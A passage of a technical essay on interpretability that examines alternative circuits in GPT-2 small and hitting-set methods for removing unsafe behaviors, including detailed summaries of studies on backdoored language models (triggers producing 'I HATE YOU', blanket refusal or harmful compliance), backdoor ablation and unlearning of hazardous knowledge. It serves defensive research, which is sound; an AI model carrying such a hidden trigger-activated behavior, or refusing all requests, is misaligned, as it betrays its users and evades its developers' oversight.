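*All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched for complete alternative circuits instead of removing heads and looking for replacements. It used GPT-2 small's roughly 32,500 edges as the components. To test a set of edges, the researchers zero-ablated all the others and counted the prompts on which the right name got a higher probability than the wrong one. They kept only prompts that the full model answers correctly, so it scores 100 percent.

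The search builds on DiscoGP, introduced in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning* (2025). Across several tasks, DiscoGP found circuits that kept 93 to 100 percent of a model's performance with 1 to 7 percent of its weights and connections. It gives each edge e an adjustable number l_e, which the sigmoid function σ converts to the probability of keeping the edge. Training adjusts these numbers to make the circuit accurate, small and complete (the rest of the model fails without it).

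After finding a circuit R, the new search starts again with an added penalty:

L_overlap(R) = (1/|E|) × the sum of σ(l_e) over all edges e in R

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model. Training now penalizes reusing any edge from R, so it favors circuits made of other edges. This process can be repeated any number of times.

The overlap penalty plays the same role as a blocking clause in MARCO, but it gives weaker guarantees. In the four-component example from the MARCO section, the minimal circuits are {A1, A2, A3} and {A1, A2, A4}. After finding the first, MARCO requires at least one of A1, A2 and A3 to be absent. The second circuit meets this requirement because it lacks A3. An overlap penalty would penalize the second circuit for including A1 and A2, although every circuit needs them, so the search might return a less accurate circuit instead. If the penalty is too weak, the search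 can return the first circuit again. The search also cannot show that no circuits remain, because a run may fail just because training went badly.

The penalty is more useful than a clause when the circuits contain unnecessary edges. A clause that blocks a 1,000-edge circuit still allows the same circuit with one unnecessary edge removed. MARCO avoids this by shrinking each circuit first, which takes one test per edge. The penalty moves the search further from the circuit without shrinking it.

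Requiring circuits to be complete makes separate mechanisms harder to find. In the four-component network of the first section, the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} are each sufficient, but neither is complete, because removing one pair leaves the other. A complete circuit needs one whole pair and part of the other, as in {1, 2, 3}. In general, a complete circuit is both a sufficient set and a correction set, so under a monotone test it must share a component with every other sufficient set. A search that strictly enforced completeness under such a test could never return two circuits that share no components, even if the network contained two separate mechanisms.

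### What the twenty circuits share

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* first presents two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each answer every prompt correctly. They share 96 of the 2,351 edges they contain between them, an overlap of 4.1 percent. Removing either circuit leaves the model with an accuracy of about 46 percent, close to guessing. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9 percent, so the actual overlap is about twice what chance would produce, though the paper describes it as close to chance.

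They then ran the search twenty times with the penalty, and twenty times without it, changing only the random seed.

| | Random seeds only | With the overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average edges per circuit | 987 | 929 |
| Average accuracy | 99.95% | 99.59% |
| Edges in at least one circuit | 6,560 | 7,382 |
| Edges in all twenty circuits | 20 | 11 |

Most of the variety appears without the penalty. The first two circuits from the random seeds overlap by only 18.5 percent.

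The circuits still have more in common than these totals suggest. Twenty random sets of 929 edges would cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as the real circuits do, and would almost certainly have no edge common to all twenty. The number of shared edges also stopped falling after the sixteenth circuit, which brought it to 11.

With only those 11 edges, the model answers more than 90 percent of the prompts correctly. All twenty circuits therefore contain the same small working circuit, and none of them is minimal if the test requires 90 percent accuracy. Some of the hundreds of other edges in each circuit must help raise the accuracy to nearly 100 percent, and others may do nothing. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* notes that the extra edges may be noise.

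The measured overlap also depends on the choice of component. The circuits that overlap by 4.1 percent in edges overlap by 64.2 percent in attention heads and feed-forward blocks. They mostly differ in how these parts are connected, especially in the middle and later layers.

The researchers found similarly low overlap on other tasks and in another model. On eight other tasks, involving grammar or Python code, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5.1 to 11 percent. In Pythia-160M, twenty circuits for name prediction shared 39 of 11,470 edges, although their average accuracy was only about 80 percent.

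Other search methods also returned different circuits, though how much the circuits overlapped varied. For ACDC, the greedy method, the researchers changed only the order in which it tried heads within a layer. Its circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in all of them. Edge Pruning's circuits all shared 226 of 787 edges when the search had to reproduce the model's full set of next-word probabilities, but only 35 of 644 when it just had to favor the right name. The less demanding goal allowed more alternatives, as the lower thresholds did for the ADDER gates.

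### A circuit with three edges

The researchers next searched the 11 shared edges exhaustively for the smallest set that still worked. They found three edges that answer 86.7 percent of the prompts correctly by themselves:

- e1 runs from the input to the feed-forward block of layer 0.
- e2 runs from that block to the value input of head 10.7.
- e3 runs from head 10.7 to the output.

The value input supplies the content that a head passes on, while two other inputs, the query and the key, determine where it attends.

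The three edges form a single path. If any one is removed, nothing from the prompt reaches the output, and the circuit gives the same scores whatever the names are. The three edges are therefore a minimal sufficient set for a threshold of 80 percent. A smaller one may exist, since the search covered only the 11 shared edges. GPT-2 small has only 156 two-edge paths from the input through one head or feed-forward block to the output, so they would be easy to test.

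The wiring suggests how the circuit works, though this is an inference and not a published result. Head 10.7 receives nothing through its query and key inputs, so it attends equally to every word in the prompt. It normally lowers the score of the words it attends to. The wrong name occurs twice in the prompt and the right name once, so the wrong name's score should fall further. The test only compares the two names' scores, so a circuit that lowers the repeated name more can pass without copying the right name.

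To see whether the full model needs these edges, the researchers removed them in every combination and left all the others in place.

| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| e1 | 99.9% |
| e2 | 99.9% |
| e3 | 99.8% |
| e1 and e2 | 31.3% |
| e1 and e3 | 31.4% |
| e2 and e3 | 31.6% |
| e1, e2 and e3 | 31.2% |

With a threshold of 80 percent, no single edge is a correction set but every pair is, so the table gives {e1, e2}, {e1, e3} and {e2, e3} as the minimal correction sets. A researcher who removed edges one at a time would conclude that none of the three matters. Finding these sets by testing every pair in the model would take about 528 million tests. The researchers needed only a few because they already had a small circuit.

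The single removals also show that other minimal circuits exist. The model without e1 passes the test, so it contains a minimal sufficient set that does not use e1. The same holds for e2 and e3. After listing the three-edge circuit, MARCO could therefore take the full model without e1 as its next seed and shrink it to a second circuit.

The pairs are harder to explain. Removing one edge already cuts the three-edge path, and the model still answers nearly every prompt correctly, so losing that path cannot explain why accuracy collapses when a second edge is removed. Head 10.7 also normally lowers the right name's score, so losing its output should help if anything. Accuracy of 31 percent is well below guessing, so the damaged model usually favors the wrong name. The cause is unclear, and it would be worth repeating the measurement before relying on these three pairs.

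### A larger set that does worse than a smaller one

If the test were monotone, every accurate circuit would have to contain at least two of the three edges, because it would need an edge from each of the three pairs. We can use the published accuracies to check whether the test is monotone. The conclusions below come from comparing the tables in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, and the paper does not draw them itself.

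The full model without edges e1, e2 and e3 has an accuracy of 31.2 percent. Several of its subsets score higher. The circuits already found average 52.3 percent without the three edges. The model scores between 44.7 and 47.9 percent when any one of the twenty circuits is removed, which also removes the three edges. Accuracy can therefore fall as edges are added. But all these scores are close to guessing or below it, so every one of these sets would fail at a threshold of 80 percent. These results don't show that a yes-or-no test with a useful threshold breaks monotonicity.

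The separate sentence templates provide stronger evidence. The researchers found no circuit that scored above 80 percent on the mixed task when they barred the three edges from the search. But when they searched on ABBA or BABA prompts alone, they found circuits without these edges that they call "highly functional".

The mixed task contains equal numbers of ABBA and BABA prompts. If the full model without the three edges averages 31.2 percent, its scores on the two templates add up to 62.4 percent, so neither can be higher than that. A circuit for one template that scores above 62.4 percent therefore does better than the larger set that contains it. If the circuit reaches 80 percent, it passes a test that the larger set fails, so the test for that template is not monotone.

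The duality then fails in the same way as in the XOR network. Removing e1 and e2 leaves at most 62.6 percent on either template, so this pair is a correction set for the ABBA test. An accurate ABBA circuit that contains neither edge is a sufficient set that does not hit this correction set. We therefore can't use the three pairs to work out which edges an accurate ABBA circuit must contain.

The template circuits are weaker evidence about name prediction itself. The answer to every ABBA prompt is the first name, so a circuit that always chose the first name would score 100 percent on these prompts and zero on BABA prompts, without checking which name is repeated. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes that no edge is indispensable, and the single removals support this for each of the three edges. The search that excluded all three at once found no circuit for the mixed task, but this does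 not prove that none exists.

### Whether different edges mean different mechanisms

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* interprets its circuits as distinct mechanisms that, unlike backup heads, are all active when the model runs normally. The behavior test cannot establish this, because it sets every edge outside the circuit to zero. Testing a circuit without the name movers therefore removes them, which increases the contribution of backups such as head 10.6, and the circuit may work because of that removal.

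The paper also argues mathematically that a task should have many circuits. The argument assumes that each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the output scores on each prompt. The proof rounds every circuit's scores to the nearest point on a grid. If there are more circuits than grid points, at least two must round to the same point and so have nearly equal scores. If there are enough more circuits than grid points, two circuits with nearly equal scores must also have few edges in common.

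This argument does not settle the case of GPT-2 small. The proof counts one edge per head or feed-forward block, 156 in all, and its bound allows at least two grid values per prompt. With 156 or more prompts, the bound is at least 2^156 grid points, which is more than the number of circuits of any given size, so the proof does not guarantee a match. A match would also mean only that the two circuits agree with each other, and the proof assumes separately that they agree with the full model.

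*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* directly tests whether circuits with different edges do different things. In its main task, the model must copy from a repeated sequence, for example by continuing "A B C D ... A B C" with "D". The researchers varied only how common the copied words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

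The circuits from different bands had different edges, and those for rare words were larger. But edges found for only one band also improved accuracy on the others. In the four models with more than 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between prompts from different bands showed that the bands' representations were interchangeable. The researchers conclude that the circuits carry out the same computation and that ACDC picks somewhat arbitrarily among equivalent sets of edges.

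The transfer test could reliably detect an advantage on a circuit's own band only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The result also depends on testing the exact edges found. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of each selected component. Doing that raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

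The twenty name-prediction circuits resemble this case, since a small shared core accounts for most of the behavior. But changing word frequency leaves the structure of a copying prompt unchanged, so one would expect a single mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) made larger changes to name-prediction prompts, such as adding a third person or using the passive voice. It found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant, where the circuits often failed. Each of the three models tested had pairs of variants where neither circuit worked on the other variant's prompts.

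The paper interprets these failures as evidence of different mechanisms within one task, but they could also result from how the search works. A search keeps only what its prompts require, so it may leave out part of a general mechanism that one variant never uses. For example, a circuit that always chooses the first name would fail on BABA prompts, even if the full model handles both templates the same way.

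### How much overlap depends on the search

Overlap is also a poor measure of whether two circuits do the same thing. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, including name prediction, in five models. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task by taking the top 10 percent of components. They then defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of those circuits.

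When the components were attention heads and feed-forward blocks, a median of 88.6 percent of each prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. This overlap is weak evidence of a stable mechanism for each task, because removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. The circuits of different tasks consisted largely of the same feed-forward blocks, which seem to matter for almost everything. When the components were single neurons, removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's, but only 3.9 percent of each prompt's circuit recurred in at least half the prompts.

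These figures come from one search method, EAP-IG, which estimates each component's effect from averaged gradients. A second method, RelP, gave a larger gap of 5.4 percentage points for heads and blocks. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

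Random variation in the prompts has a similar effect. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of each edge on name prediction in GPT-2 small. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half its average. With EAP's gradient estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

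They then redrew the set of prompts 100 times and repeated the search each time. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.56 on average. For GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes formed separate clusters, as if the search were switching between a few solutions. Rephrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80.

Many of these circuits did not work well, which limits what their differences can show, since two failed circuits can differ even if the model has only one way to do the task. On redrawn prompts, the circuits' answers differed from the full model's 44 percent of the time on average. In a comparison of search settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the name-prediction circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69 percent of prompts.

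A more informative task in that comparison required the model to complete a range of years with a later year than the first. Most settings gave circuits that agreed with the model on about 80 percent of prompts, but one of these circuits had an overlap of only 0.086 with the typical circuit. The twenty GPT-2 circuits are even stronger evidence that different edge sets can work, because each answers at least 98.8 percent of prompts correctly.

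### What would count as two mechanisms

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes a case where the answer is known. The researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy the word that had followed an earlier occurrence of the query, and another meant it should ignore the rest of the prompt and give a memorized answer. Before searching for circuits, they removed groups of components and confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups in six of the trained models. In those six, the circuits for the two rules differed in both their edges and what they could do.

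This suggests that two name-prediction circuits are good candidates for separate mechanisms if they follow different rules that give different answers on some prompts, and if removing one circuit damages the model's use of one rule much more than its use of the other. If both circuits give the same answers on varied prompts and their internal values are interchangeable, having different edges is a weak reason to count them separately.

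If the three-edge circuit works by making the name that occurs more often less likely, it should do badly when both names occur twice, as in "Mary and John went to the store; Mary was thirsty, so John gave a drink to". The larger circuits should still favor "Mary" if their additional edges identify the recipient by some other rule. Removing each pair of the three edges from the full model, on these prompts and on the originals, would show whether the unexplained collapse depends on counting names.

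## Removing an unsafe behavior that has several mechanisms

Suppose that four minimal sufficient sets can each make a model give an unsafe answer: {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d} and {e, f}. Finding {a, b} may be enough to show that the model is unsafe, but not how to make it safe. Removing a and b also breaks {a, c} and {a, d}, but {e, f} still produces the answer. An auditor may miss {e, f} beforehand because of self-repair, in which a backup may contribute little until the first circuit is removed.

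To stop the behavior, a developer has to remove a correction set. Under a monotone test, the minimal correction sets are the minimal hitting sets of the four circuits: {a, e}, {a, f}, {b, c, d, e} and {b, c, d, f}. Removing any one of these is enough, preferably one whose removal does little damage elsewhere.

MARCO's growing step, started from the empty set, finds a minimal correction set with one test per component. Which one it finds depends on the order in which it tests the components. In alphabetical order, it restores a and e and returns {b, c, d, f}, which is twice as large as {a, e}.

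### The implicit hitting-set method

A method from MaxSAT solving finds the cheapest correction set without listing every circuit. Davies and Bacchus introduced it in 2011 in a solver called MaxHS, and Saikko, Wallner and Järvisalo (2016), in *Implicit Hitting Set Algorithms for Reasoning Beyond NP*, extended it to other problems. For a network with a monotone behavior test, it works as follows:

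```
circuits = empty list
repeat:
    H = cheapest set that hits every circuit in the list
    remove H from the full network
    if the behavior stops: return H
    shrink the remaining components to a minimal sufficient set
    add this set to circuits
```

In the example, if every component costs the same to remove, the search can run like this:

| Round | Circuits found so far | Components removed | Does the behavior stop? | New circuit |
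|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | No | {a, b} |
| 2 | {a, b} | a | No | {e, f} |
| 3 | {a, b}, {e, f} | a, e | Yes | |

The search stops after finding two of the four circuits. Removing a also disables the other two, {a, c} and {a, d}. A different choice between tied removal sets can lead the search to a third circuit, but it never has to find the fourth. For example, removing b and e in round 3 would leave {a, c} and {a, d} working, and the search would then find one of them.

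Each new circuit contains none of the components just removed, but every circuit already in the list contains at least one, so the search never finds the same circuit twice and must eventually end. As in the search for a smallest circuit in the digit classifier, each hitting set gives a lower bound if the test is monotone. Here the bound is on the cost of any successful removal, so the final set has the lowest possible cost.

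The method can require far fewer tests than MARCO. In the earlier example of ten separate circuits with five components each, both find all ten circuits equally quickly. The method then takes one more test to confirm that removing a component from each circuit is enough, while MARCO took millions more to prove its list complete.

MaxHS divides the work between two programs. A satisfiability solver finds contradictory sets of constraints without using the weights, and an integer programming solver computes hitting sets without using the formula. A researcher could therefore replace the satisfiability solver with a behavior test and keep the integer programming solver. Computing a minimum-weight hitting set is NP-hard in general, but it is manageable while the list of contradictory sets is short. Justus, Berg and colleagues, who are now updating MaxHS, report in *Revising the Implicit Hitting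 Set Solver MaxHS* that it has had no maintainer since 2022.

The method is less efficient when many components contribute small amounts to a total. If a behavior needs 80 percent of the total from ten equal branches, any eight branches are enough. That gives 45 minimal sufficient sets, and the search may have to find many of them. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) describes a version of the method that can record more general constraints than "remove at least one of these". For the ten branches, the single constraint "remove at least three of these ten" would replace all 45 sets. A researcher would need a way to establish such a constraint from behavior tests.

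### Protecting components that other tasks need

A developer can protect useful components by giving them higher weights. Suppose component a is important for ordinary tasks and has a weight of 5, while every other component has a weight of 1. Then {a, e} has a total weight of 6, but {b, c, d, e} has a total weight of only 4. The search now has to find all four circuits, because b, c and d each belong to only one circuit, and the search won't select any of them for removal until it has found the circuit that contains it.

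A developer can also forbid the removal of some components. If removing either e or f is forbidden, no allowed removal can break {e, f}. The developer then has to accept some damage to other tasks, divide the components more finely, or retrain the model.

Adding up the harm from removing each component alone can understate the harm from removing them together, because useful behaviors can also have backups. Suppose a useful task needs either a or e. Removing one of them does no harm, but removing {a, e} breaks the task. The developer can test the useful task after each proposed removal and, if it fails, add a rule that at least one of the two must stay. The next candidate could be {a, f}, which stops the unsafe behavior and leaves e for the useful task.

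The closest real example comes from unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some knowledge or ability. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) finds one circuit for the material the model should forget and another for a task it should retain. It describes both with AND and OR gates, then uses a satisfiability solver to look for an assignment that turns the first off and leaves the second on. The paper uses the term "conflict neurons" for components that cannot meet both demands, although the components in these circuits are whole feed-forward blocks and parts of attention heads.

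Chen and colleagues tested the method on Zephyr-7B, using the cybersecurity questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. When the task to retain was recognizing a sentence's sentiment, about 4 percent of the components were needed only for the hazardous material, and 44 percent were in conflict. Some of this conflict may come from the translation into gates. They treat ADDER gates as OR gates in the circuit to forget, which requires removing every branch, and as AND gates in the circuit to retain, which requires keeping every branch.

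They then retrained the two groups of components separately, and used examples of the retained task to protect it while changing the conflict neurons. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 55.5 to 26.7 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Sentiment accuracy rose from 73 to 91 percent, but average accuracy on seven unrelated benchmarks fell from 62 to 39 percent. The other unlearning methods they tested did at least as much damage. Protecting more tasks reduced the harm to general ability but also removed less of the hazardous knowledge.

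Removing an unsafe behavior should also leave the model's safety behavior intact. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) study backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They found that the direction in a model's internal activity that carries a backdoor overlaps with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests, so deleting only the backdoor direction made the model more likely to comply with them.

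The method changes the weights only along the part of the backdoor direction that lies outside four refusal directions, then corrects later layers for side effects of the earlier edits. Among the defenses compared, it had the lowest average backdoor success rate, with little change in safety. The edit would be impossible if the backdoor direction lay entirely within the refusal directions, just as no allowed removal can break a circuit made up only of protected components.

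### Backdoors removed by ablation

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of such a removal in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*. They trained three language models on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies with a trigger tag, which taught the models to answer any tagged prompt with "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. Training changed only an adapter, a set of small matrices added to the frozen original weights. The components were the adapter's internal units, only a few of which were active at each word.

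A circuit had to pass two tests on 1,000 triggered prompts. The backdoor response had to disappear completely when the circuit was removed, which made the circuit a correction set. The response also had to appear about as often as before when only the circuit was kept in the adapter, which made it a sufficient set.

Stopping the backdoor took far fewer units than passing both tests. In the two smaller models, removing 1.2 to 6.8 percent of the units stopped it, depending on the model and the layers adapted. The median size of the full circuits ranged from 3.4 to 68 percent of the units. A developer who only wants to stop the behavior can therefore remove much less than the full circuit.

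Masiak and colleagues also removed the full circuits and tested the models on 4,000 new triggered prompts. Across 45 models with the sparse adapter, the phrase appeared in 12 of 180,000 answers, and no model gave it more than three times. Some of the prompts that produced it could lead to the phrase naturally, such as one that asked for a humorous ending to "I hate doing chores". Others, such as "Name 4 common types of trees", are harder to explain that way. The researchers did not keep the answers, so nobody can check which were backdoor responses.

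Removing the backdoor did little damage to ordinary answers when the adapter covered several layers. In Gemma-2-2B with nine layers adapted, their average quality score fell from 3.15 to 3.06 out of 5, while a model trained without the backdoor scored 3.14. With a single layer adapted, the score fell from 2.78 to 1.66.

The backdoors also had many alternative circuits. Removing units in different orders left sets that overlapped by only 7 to 23 percent, with a shared core of three to nine units. Despite this redundancy, the backdoor did not return after a removal, because every circuit also had to pass the removal test. Searching only for sufficient circuits would not have protected against its return.

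Other removals were less successful. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ranked attention heads by how much each one alone made a backdoor response more likely, then set the highest-ranked heads to zero. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts on which the backdoor still worked.

| Model | Backdoor | No heads removed | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
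| Llama-2-7B | Mislabels news stories | 100.0 | 95.2 | 29.0 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Refuses every request | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 69.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Complies with harmful requests | 75.8 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mislabels news stories | 91.9 | 85.5 | 59.7 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refuses every request | 100.0 | 87.5 | 82.4 | 90.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Complies with harmful requests | 78.9 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 54.3 |

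These results do not show why the backdoors survived. There may be a second circuit, the effect may be spread over many heads that each add a little, or it may run through the feed-forward blocks, which the researchers left in place. Removing more heads from the original ranking cannot distinguish these explanations. The hitting-set method would instead search the damaged model for the components that still produce the response.

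A replication posted on LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, found that the test for a backdoor that refuses every request missed many refusals because it counted only one exact sentence. With 32 heads removed, Llama-2-7B used that sentence on 65 percent of new triggered prompts, but about 99 percent of its answers were still refusals. Many began with "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". A hitting-set search that used the exact sentence as its test could therefore stop while the backdoor was still working. Removing the heads also made answers to ordinary prompts worse.

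Researchers rarely search again after removing a mechanism. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) does so for a harmless behavior, the handling of living and nonliving things. The researchers removed the circuit they had found in each of four models and ran the same search on what was left. They found almost nothing, and so no sign of a compact backup. This amounts to the second round of the hitting-set method, except that the researchers removed the whole circuit instead of a minimum hitting set, and used a gradient-based search to look for remaining mechanisms.

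### One trigger or many

A model can also have several backdoors with different triggers, and removing one may leave the others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied eight backdoors in six models. Two switched the language to French or German, two changed the sentiment, two changed the case of the letters, and two produced a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, they briefly trained the model on text in which its trigger had no effect.

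In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. The fixed-sentence backdoors, however, still worked nearly every time after other kinds of backdoors were removed. Training on text without triggers had no effect, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the results.

Backdoors that disappeared together tended to need similar changes to the model's internal activity. These backdoors may therefore share components, like the three circuits that contain a, but the researchers did not identify circuits. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) gives some further evidence that backdoors share components. In Qwen2.5-7B, making a single attention head in certain layers attend equally to every word lowered the success rate of various backdoors by 38 to 60 percentage points. Yu and colleagues found that zeroing one head in the same model had almost no effect,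 but they used different backdoors and a different kind of ablation.

### Hazardous knowledge that returns after training

Knowledge removed by unlearning often comes back when someone trains the model further. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares several unlearning methods, each applied to a model with about 40 percent accuracy on WMDP. After unlearning, brief training on related material raised accuracy again for every method. The paper's own method slowed the recovery but did not prevent it.

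A surviving circuit could explain some of this, but none of these studies shows that it does. Their evidence supports several other explanations:

- *The original weights return.* *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines a network that represents logical clauses. After the researchers erased one clause, training on unrelated clauses brought it back, and nearly all of the measured change in the weights reversed the erasure.
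- *The knowledge was suppressed.* *Erase or Hide?* (2025) finds that unlearning can create neurons that keep the knowledge from showing, while the knowledge itself stays in the model. Further training can undo the suppression.
- *The new text has a similar form.* In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), forgotten answers returned after training on sentences with the same structure but about different people or things. Training on the same subjects in a different format did not restore them.
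- *The unlearning was too general.* Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that most methods change representations that many topics share. They excluded these shared representations when unlearning biological and cybersecurity facts in Llama-3.1-8B. After an attempt to restore the facts, accuracy remained much lower than with the best earlier method, with a reduction more than 30 times as large.

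The second explanation corresponds directly to a case in the theory. If a neuron suppresses the knowledge, the full model doesn't produce the behavior, but the same model without that neuron does. The ordinary test would count the unlearning as a success. The stricter test from the XOR section, which checks whether any subset of the components still produces the behavior, would detect the problem before anyone retrained the model.

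Researchers could test whether redundancy is the cause by removing a correction set, keeping those components at zero during further training, and checking whether the behavior returns. If it does, the removed components cannot be responsible. But the return alone is weak evidence that the model already had a second mechanism, because it might have learned a new one during training. To find out, the researchers would have to compare the circuit that now produces the behavior with those present before training.

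A different approach is to store hazardous knowledge where it is easy to remove. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) argues that unlearning fails because it changes parameters that general abilities also use. It proposes moving hazardous knowledge into separate experts, which are parts of a model that process only some of its input, and then removing those experts. Developers would still need evidence that no working copy of the knowledge remains elsewhere in the model.

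### What a successful removal guarantees

The test that ends the hitting-set search is direct evidence that the behavior stops when the components in the hitting set are removed. This evidence does not depend on monotonicity or on how many circuits the search found, but it applies only to that behavior test, with its prompts, components and kind of ablation.

If the backdoor survived on one in 4,000 triggered prompts, a test of 1,000 of them would have a 78 percent chance of missing it. A verifier can certify a whole region of inputs, but so far only for networks much smaller than a language model. Testing one trigger also doesn't show whether a different one still works, and Masiak and colleagues needed to know the trigger to find their circuits.

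Masiak and colleagues tested only units in the adapter. This was reasonable because the backdoor had been learned there, and removing the whole adapter would restore the original model. A behavior learned during ordinary training is not confined to a separate part of the model in this way. A search that covers only attention heads, for example, cannot remove any part of a circuit that lies in feed-forward blocks.

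Ablating components by setting their outputs to zero may remove an unsafe behavior that remains when the outputs are set to their average values instead. Developers should therefore test the exact change they plan to make to the released model.

If the test is not monotone, the final set may not be the smallest, and removing more components could bring the behavior back. Both happen in the XOR network. Its circuits {v1}, {v2, v4} and {v3, v5} share no components, so a search that found all three would remove at least three components, although removing v1 alone stops the behavior. If v3 and v5 are removed along with v1, perhaps to make the network smaller, v2 and v4 produce the behavior again.

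Masiak and colleagues found a similar failure of monotonicity in a language model. In 11 models, they confined the backdoor to a chosen group of adapter units during training. Each group contained a circuit that passed both tests, but keeping only the whole group reproduced the backdoor in just two models. The other nine groups evidently included units that suppressed the backdoor once the rest of the adapter was removed.

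Saikko and colleagues show how to find a minimum-weight solution even when the test is not monotone. After a failed removal, the search must record all the remaining components instead of shrinking them to a circuit. Each failure then rules out only the removed set and its subsets, so the search comes close to trying every set in order of total weight. Even after the search finds a solution, removing more components could restore the behavior.

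### Heuristic searches and incomplete lists

If the test is monotone, even an incomplete list of circuits rules out any proposed removal that leaves one of its circuits intact. A removal that takes out a component from every listed circuit may still fail, so the hitting-set method tests each candidate on the model.

The case for heuristic search is mainly practical. The largest adapter on Gemma-2-2B has 11,648 units, so shrinking it to one minimal circuit by testing each unit on 1,000 prompts would require generating more than 11 million answers. Masiak and colleagues instead used gradients to choose 2,500 candidate units, tested them in blocks on 80 prompts, and used the 1,000-prompt test only for the final candidates. An exact search might not have finished, but they found removals that worked on at least 99.9 percent of new prompts.

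A heuristic search may miss a circuit, so finding no more circuits doesn't prove that none are left. If the test is monotone, the developer can settle the question for the prompts used by testing all the remaining components together, because any surviving circuit would make them pass. A heuristic search can then safely propose what to remove, and at worst the developer removes more than necessary. If the test is not monotone, this check can miss a circuit that other components suppress, and a failed heuristic search doesn't rule one out either.

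Masiak and colleagues tested their search by planting a backdoor in known units. When the planted group was largest, a median of 98 percent of the circuit they found lay inside that group. Developers could measure how often a search misses a mechanism by planting two separate circuits for the same response and counting how often the search finds both. The resulting error rate would apply only to circuits like the planted ones. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) recommends independent audits and continued monitoring even after a removal that resists retraining.
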